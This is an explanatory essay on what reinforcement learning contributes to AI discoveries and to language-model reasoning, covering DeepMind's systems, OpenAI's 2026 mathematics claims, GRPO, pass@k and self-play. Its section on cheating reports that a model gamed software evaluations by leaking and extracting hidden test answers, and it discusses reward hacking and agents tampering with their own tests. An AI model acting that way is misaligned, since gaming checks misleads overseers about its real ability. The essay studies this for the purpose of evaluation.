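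AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. AlphaTensor had beaten Strassen at this size only in arithmetic modulo 2. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous best was 592. Google says AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

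In one important case, a general language model with an evaluator did better than AlphaTensor, the specialised RL system DeepMind had built for the problem. This is evidence against the claim that scientific discovery needs self-play or RL from scratch.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is DeepMind's most famous scientific program. It earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People often mistakenly list it with AlphaGo and AlphaZero as a success of RL because it came from the same company and has a similar name.

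DeepMind trained AlphaFold by supervised learning, in which a network sees examples together with the correct answers. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over about half a century. It also learned from some of its own more confident predictions, but it chose no actions and received no reward. AlphaFold is excellent evidence that neural networks can speed up biology, but it isn't evidence for either thesis.

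### The mathematics results of 2026

In 2026 language models moved from competition problems to research. In February OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct, but that experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether a proof is correct without expert review.

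By the summer the claims were much larger. In May a model produced a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with more results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven with a million-dollar prize. According to the account that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to produce the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

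On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from the same unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Another result concerns matrix multiplication, the subject of AlphaTensor. The best methods for multiplying very large n by n matrices had needed about n^2.37 steps, and thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz on the new figure of n^2.25. That figure applies as matrices grow without limit, and nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

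Some manuscripts have been checked much more than others. At the time of release, 127 of the 372 problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, although some news reports said it had confirmed them.

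OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. His estimate seems reasonable, since many experts had a strong motive to find mistakes and found few in the first weeks.

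Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). The question itself is also disputed. Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

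OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released its models' output for two of them, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third, a 1,147-page proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically well founded, was still with a committee of five physicists. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that the proof checker Lean had confirmed the results, but outsiders can't examine the Yang–Mills proof because OpenAI hasn't released it.

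The model's reliability is also hard to judge. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% of them led to published results. The true success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant. Sutherland has asked for a list of the problems the model failed to solve, but OpenAI has not provided one.

### What is known about the training

OpenAI has said very little about how it trained this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports the company's statement that the model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These details about the procedure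 and computing power describe how OpenAI used the model but don't explain why it performed so well.

The best clue to the 2026 model's approach comes from an older OpenAI model, which solved five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025 in ordinary language, without Lean or other tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) reports that OpenAI credited general-purpose RL and heavy computation while the model worked on its answers. The 2026 model probably continues this approach, but OpenAI has not confirmed it or compared versions with and without RL.

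No public source says that OpenAI trained the model by self-play. Some mathematicians told Scientific American that certain questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing questions during research does not show that the model was trained on problems it set itself.

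Human input is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on Navier–Stokes together and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer on that point. OpenAI denies that it used their data or ideas. If their drafts had reached the model, the proof would be weaker evidence of independent discovery, but this wouldn't explain hundreds of other results.

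The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that a trained model can do original mathematics, but only weakly indicate which part of its training made this possible. They are compatible with the weak thesis but provide almost no evidence about the strong one, since nobody has claimed that the model started without human text.

### How much depends on automatic checking

Most of these systems had a fast and cheap way to find out whether they had succeeded:

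| System | What the automatic check confirms | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | The method multiplies all matrices correctly | Whether fewer multiplications save time |
| AlphaDev | The routine sorts the test lists, and how fast | Whether it is fast on other processors |
| AlphaProof | The proof establishes the Lean statement | Whether the statement matches the problem |
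| AlphaEvolve | The program's score | Whether the score measures the right thing |

The check supplies the reward that RL needs and makes the discoveries credible. Most of AlphaTensor's games could be useless without doing harm, because the researchers could discard them and keep the best.

Researchers chose these problems partly because computers could check the answers, so the successes don't show how well the methods would work elsewhere, or whether RL with enough compute would make discoveries in every science.

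OpenAI's manuscripts are the best reason to doubt that formal checking is always necessary. More than half of the main results had no Lean proof, and many of these are probably correct. The model seems to have learned to recognise a sound argument in ordinary language. If it can do this in mathematics, it might also learn to judge a plan for an experiment or an explanation in biology. But OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American in 2025 that the tasks that matter for general AI would be harder to mark as right or wrong than olympiad problems.

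Mathematics has an advantage over fields that depend on experiments, because everything needed to judge a proof is in the proof and the definitions. A good enough reader can find any error by reasoning alone. Finding out whether a new drug damages the liver takes an experiment, so even a model with perfect judgement would have to wait for the results or rely on someone else's.

### When an experiment takes weeks

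Medicine, ecology, agriculture and much of materials science have no quick way to check a proposed answer. A field trial of a new crop takes a season, and a study of whether a drug prolongs life can take years. Economists usually can't run an experiment on a whole country.

AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run took 4.9 million games. If each game were a two-week experiment and a laboratory could run 100 at a time, the same amount of practice would take almost 1,900 years. EfficientZero played each Atari game for two hours, making about 100,000 decisions. At one experiment per decision, the same laboratory would still need around 40 years.

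Scientists have several ways around this, the best of which is an accurate simulator, where one exists. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a program in simulation to shape the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, and the program then worked in the real reactor. This was possible because physicists already knew the relevant equations well. No comparable simulator exists for a human body or a rainforest.

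A second option is a network that predicts the results of experiments from past ones. AlphaFold can do this for protein structures in minutes, where a laboratory might need months. But it had to learn from existing experiments, and few fields have a collection as large and uniform as the one for proteins. Like MuZero's learned model, such a network is least reliable for cases unlike its training data, so a program that searches for high predicted scores will tend to find cases the network overrates.

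Researchers can also use a quicker substitute measurement, such as whether a drug kills cancer cells in a dish rather than whether it helps patients. This gives results in days, but they may be misleading. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved, often despite promising laboratory results. A program rewarded for laboratory results would be even more likely to find drugs that look good only in the laboratory.

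Finally, a program can choose its experiments more carefully. A common method estimates the likely result of each experiment and how uncertain that estimate is, then tries the options that are promising or poorly understood. This resembles the bonus for rarely tried moves in AlphaGo Zero's search, but it is meant to work within dozens or hundreds of trials instead of millions. The method depends heavily on a good starting estimate. A model trained on the scientific literature can provide one, while a program with random weights would have to use its first experiments to rediscover what chemists already know.

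## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, 2022–2026

Developers now commonly train language models with RL after pretraining. The policy is the model's rule for choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), and writing one complete answer corresponds to playing one game.

### Rewards from preferences and rewards from checks

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is a well-known example of RL from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. RL then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes RL possible for tasks such as conversation, where no program can check the answer. But the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and after long training the language model tends to write answers that the reward model overrates.

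RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preference rewards with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program on test cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that they limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), adding preference rewards was feasible only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

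### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek also trained a more experimental version, R1-Zero, using only automatic checks to determine rewards. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually have a model imitate good example answers before RL. DeepSeek skipped this stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

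The training repeated five steps:

1. The model received a question in a field such as mathematics, programming or logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. It wrote 16 answers to the same question, choosing tokens partly at random so that the answers differed.
3. A program gave each answer a reward for a correct result and another for following the required format. It did not judge the reasoning.
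4. The training procedure compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15.
5. It made the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Without the format reward, a question with 4 correct answers out of 16 has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

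This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, it limits how much each update can change the model. PPO needs a second network to predict the reward, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the model is large, so GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the current model every 400 steps, which allowed the model to drift far from where it started.

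R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 answers each), slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. This is far above the average human contestant's score, which is a much lower standard than Lee Sedol's play.

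The answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens as the model began to check its work and try alternatives. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct results and the right format, and these habits spread because they led to correct results. At one point in training, the model suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

R1-Zero learned without examples of reasoning chosen for the purpose, but it still relied on human data. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero also didn't use self-play, since it had no opponent and did not set its own questions. The increase in its score from 15.6% to 77.9% is good evidence that RL can greatly improve a pretrained model. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives the model new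 abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it already has.

### The pass@k dispute

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but it will probably succeed if it gets a few hundred. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance is:

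pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL versions solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights outscored its RL version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, and less likely to find some others.

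RL can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

A base model could also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems by hand. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of the hardest, and at least one answer had sound reasoning for 24 of them. For the RL version, the figure was 23 of 25. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

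Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on answers written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when training does add them.

If RL could never extend what the base model can do in many attempts, the base model would set the limit, which would count against the weak thesis. The increase in reliability is still valuable. Someone asking a medical question can't use 256 answers if only one is correct and they don't know which. A model whose success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 80% has, in the ordinary sense, learned to solve it.

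### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with RL for an unusually long time, reported that this broadened the range of problems the model could solve. Later work suggests that the outcome depends on the problems. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1,024, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%.

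Large models are difficult to study partly because nobody knows exactly what data they were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model entirely on computer-generated arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with RL on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

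RL never improved pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which the model could already solve. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were far too hard did not produce the same benefit.

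Greater reliability on each step can by itself explain such gains on longer problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of completing each step. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

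*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the frequent drop in pass@k under ordinary RL to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a training problem right, its chance of success on each attempt is probably around one in eight, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can barely raise this figure, but it can make the model use fewer kinds of solution and so fail on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

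Chen and colleagues then gave more weight to problems the model hadn't yet solved and left out most of those it had. GRPO can't learn from a group of 16 failures, but their method makes each failed answer less likely, which leaves more probability for alternatives. The table gives their results in percent:

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
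|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| New method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The new method kept most of GRPO's gain in first-attempt accuracy without solving fewer problems when allowed 256 attempts. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the method's ten-point lead over the base model is a difference of three problems.

Chen and colleagues also found that after ordinary RL, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. This is weaker evidence, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256. Chance alone may explain some of the newly solved problems.

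Other remedies suggest the loss is avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that standard RL was most likely to harm performance on problems the base model solved only rarely. It recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to about 20 very hard problems before each of three rounds of RL. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. But a teacher model wrote those solutions, so some of the new ability came from the teacher.

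The effect of RL may also depend on when it begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but mainly improved pass@1 if the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to RL.

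Whether RL expands what a model can do is still disputed. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) states without qualification that it does not, citing a Qwen model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a set of 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem. The controlled experiments are more convincing, and they indicate that RL can extend a model's abilities if the training problems are just within its reach. Many published RL runs have used problems that were too easy for this.

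Most of these studies used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training. Outside researchers can't repeat them on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the versions from before RL.

### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time measuring how RL improves with scale. The share of held-out mathematics problems that their models solved followed an S-shaped curve:

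R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems at the start of training, has a ceiling of 60%, and gets halfway between the two after 2,000 processor-hours, with B = 1. It solves 40% of the problems at that point, 52% after 8,000 hours and about 58% after 32,000. The first fourfold increase in compute therefore adds 12 percentage points, and the second adds about 6.

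The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that some training methods that looked best in small experiments had lower ceilings, which made them a poor choice for long runs. Their own recipe had a ceiling of 61%. Calculating the network's final outputs more precisely, an apparently minor change, had raised it from 52%.

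These curves look less favourable than those for Hex, where strength rose steadily with compute until the program played perfectly. The ceiling here was well below 100%, but it applies only to one model with one set of training problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. The results therefore show that more practice on the same problems eventually stops helping, and leave open how far a developer could get by also enlarging the model and finding new problems.

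Predictions are also less reliable outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of their runs, and how accurate their forecasts were depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL has a more basic weakness. A model learns from every token of text in pretraining, but in RL with a pass/fail check it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a result.

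Information theory measures how much such a result can convey. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is:

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When a model's success rate on a problem is 50%, the result of one attempt provides 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit of information, the maximum for a pass-or-fail result. At 1%, it provides 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. The model would need about 12 attempts at such a hard problem to get as much information as from one attempt at a problem it solves half the time.

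Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text conveys about 3 bits for most of training. The result of a 10,000-token RL answer conveys at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. If the task takes a million tokens, as a long programming task may, the result conveys about 3 million times less per token than pretraining text.

By this estimate, the correctness of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could convey at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text conveyed about 5.5 terabytes, roughly 8 million times as much. So little information could raise the AIME score that much only if the model already had most of what it needed, which fits the view that RL mainly selects among existing abilities.

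Ord infers that RL is good at developing narrow skills to a high level but poor at producing broad ability. His examples include DeepMind's Atari work, where training on one game usually impeded learning another. He expects the gains from RL to stay concentrated in the subjects developers train on, whereas more pretraining used to bring improvements that nobody had planned.

Ord points out several limits of his argument. The figures are upper bounds, and a model may not absorb everything its pretraining text conveys. Much of that text has little value, while the result of a task is nearly always relevant to the task. Developers can also give partial credit, which conveys more information than a pass or fail.

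AlphaZero is another reason for caution, because it went from random weights to superhuman play even though the results of its 44 million chess games could convey at most about 9 megabytes. A small amount of information can be enough if computation can work out its consequences, just as a whole branch of mathematics can follow from a few axioms. But AlphaZero had a great advantage over R1-Zero, because its search used exact rules and gave the network a target for every move. R1-Zero's training applied a single result to every token of an answer, including the mistakes in correct answers and the good steps in wrong ones.

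In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute, the calculation a model does while answering, typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute would therefore improve results only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. He concludes that developers got large gains at first because they had used so little RL, and that most future gains will require longer and more expensive answers.

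The low information per token in RL means that it needs a lot of compute from the start, but this doesn't fully explain why each further increase in compute helps less. Part of the reason may be that answers get longer as training goes on, which lowers the information per token.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on RL scaling. Falling costs are a good answer to worries about price, since an expensive ability may soon become cheap, but they don't show that RL itself scales well. The shortage of data weakens optimistic forecasts as much as pessimistic ones.

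### Transfer beyond mathematics and code

Researchers can test Ord's prediction about breadth by training a model on mathematics and testing it on other tasks, as Cheng and colleagues did with their Qwen and Gemma models. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse, although they had trained on the same problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but did not improve its performance on every task.

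One explanation for how RL affects performance on other tasks distinguishes the choice of a strategy from its execution. In a sample of 240 questions, a Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. The preference for certain strategies carries over to tasks that resemble the training problems in some way. For example, if training on mathematics makes a model more likely to derive an answer step by step and less likely to list all the possibilities, it will improve on a physics problem that requires a derivation and get worse at a scheduling puzzle that requires trying many options.

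Transfer also depends on what the model already knows. Zhang and colleagues tested whether arithmetic skills carry over to word problems set in an unfamiliar context. When that context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to produce transfer, even though half of the RL problems used it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems in the new context. For the weak thesis, this means pretraining has to include at least a little of each subject before RL can build on it.

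Many tests in other subjects still have a single correct answer, so they don't show whether a model improves at work that no program can grade. DeepSeek's results provide some evidence on this, because the company scored R1 after each training stage. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use another AI model to judge answers to open-ended requests:

| Training stage | AIME 2024, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | ArenaHard, before → after |
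|---|---|---|---|
| RL on reasoning problems with automatic checks | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| Final RL stage, with preference rewards added | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Training on problems with checkable answers greatly improved mathematics scores but had little effect on the open-ended tests. The open-ended scores rose sharply once training directly rewarded the kind of answer people prefer. AI judges may overvalue a pleasing style, so the second row probably overstates how much more useful the answers became. Even so, the first row shows that getting better at mathematics doesn't automatically make a model better at everything else.

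Guo and colleagues describe RL for tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, as an open problem. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can effectively verify. This prediction is close to the weak thesis but covers only tasks that can be checked.

The evidence from small open models may understate what the largest models can do. For example, scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026, but RL may have been only one of several causes. The public experiments suggest that gains from RL transfer partially to other tasks, in ways that are hard to predict.

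### Cheating and what scores mean

Rewarding a model for passing a test also rewards it for cheating on the test. Scores can also rise without either cheating or better reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that their base model scored higher when the grader accepted a correct answer in any marked box rather than only in one position. They attribute part of the gain from short RL runs to models learning the expected answer format.

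Cheating was a much more serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model can complete it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

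| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 was not far ahead of its competitors.

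METR did not establish that RL caused the cheating, and it notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. RL is a plausible cause because an automatic check rewards an undetected exploit as much as an honest solution. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of this danger, but GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows that test programs are vulnerable too. Unlike a chess program, which can't change the rules to win, a programming agent often works on the same computer that runs its tests and may be able to tamper with them.

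One remedy is to reward correct steps as well as a correct result. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking on arithmetic problems, where a program could verify every step. The method is harder to apply to a large software project, because there may be many good ways to do the work and no list of correct steps.

### What developers disclose about RL's share

Developers have published more about how much RL they use than about how much it contributes. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero used 100,000 processor-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

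RL's share of a model's training compute can differ from its share of the model's improvement. RL took up a small part of R1-Zero's training but accounted for the whole rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, because DeepSeek applied only RL to a fixed base model. Commercial releases usually differ in more than their RL, so DeepSeek's before-and-after comparison from January 2025 remains much more informative about RL's effect than the public information about the leading models of 2026.

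## Self-play by language models and from no data, 2025–2026

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved through RL on practice questions that people had collected. A language model that writes its own questions wouldn't depend on them. Several research groups built such systems in 2025, and most saw quick improvement followed by a plateau or decline. In September 2026, another group trained small networks from random weights, using only data that the networks had generated.

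### Proposer, solver and verifier

Most of these systems use asymmetric self-play with three roles. A proposer writes a problem, a solver makes several attempts at it, and a verifier judges the attempts. The solver earns reward for correct answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. The proposer and the solver are either two copies of one pretrained model or a single network with different instructions for each role.

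Absolute Zero, from 2025, uses short programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver must then supply a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples. For example, if the program squares a number and adds 1, an input of 4 gives 17. A solver asked for an input that gives 17 can answer 4 or −4, and running the program confirms either answer. This check is reliable even if the proposer couldn't have solved its own problem.

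R-Zero, also from 2025, uses questions in ordinary language and has no outside check on the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If six out of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the formulas for the proposer's reward. With p as the share of attempts that succeed, they are:

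Absolute Zero: reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p = 0

R-Zero: reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½| − penalty for similar questions

In R-Zero, an attempt succeeds if it agrees with the most common answer, so p is never zero.

| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero therefore favours problems that the solver rarely gets right, while R-Zero favours those on which the answers are evenly split.

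### What "zero data" excludes

The researchers call this kind of training "zero data" because the RL stage uses no questions or answers written by people. But the starting models had already learned from human text, and people wrote the instructions for each role. For Absolute Zero, people also chose the three types of task.

A proposer's questions depend heavily on that earlier training. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each without examples. Different models produced noticeably different collections. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 on a measure of how many distinct kinds of request a collection contains, compared with 20.0 for a set of 175 human-written requests. When the researchers used the whole human set to prompt new requests, the score rose to 29.1.

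Yu, Liang and colleagues compared Absolute Zero and R-Zero with methods that use human questions. Their own method, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human examples at a time and also trains the solver on some of them. General-Reasoner trained on the full collection of 232,000 human questions. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, with the Absolute Zero results taken from an earlier report:

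| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, with 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Self-play clearly improved both models, but the gains varied widely between tests. With R-Zero, the smaller model gained 18 points on school-level word problems, which accounts for almost a third of its average gain. On the hardest reasoning test it gained only 2.3 points, from 8.1 to 10.4. The larger model could already solve about 91% of the school problems and gained much less overall. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, as in other short RL runs.

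### Games, software and robots

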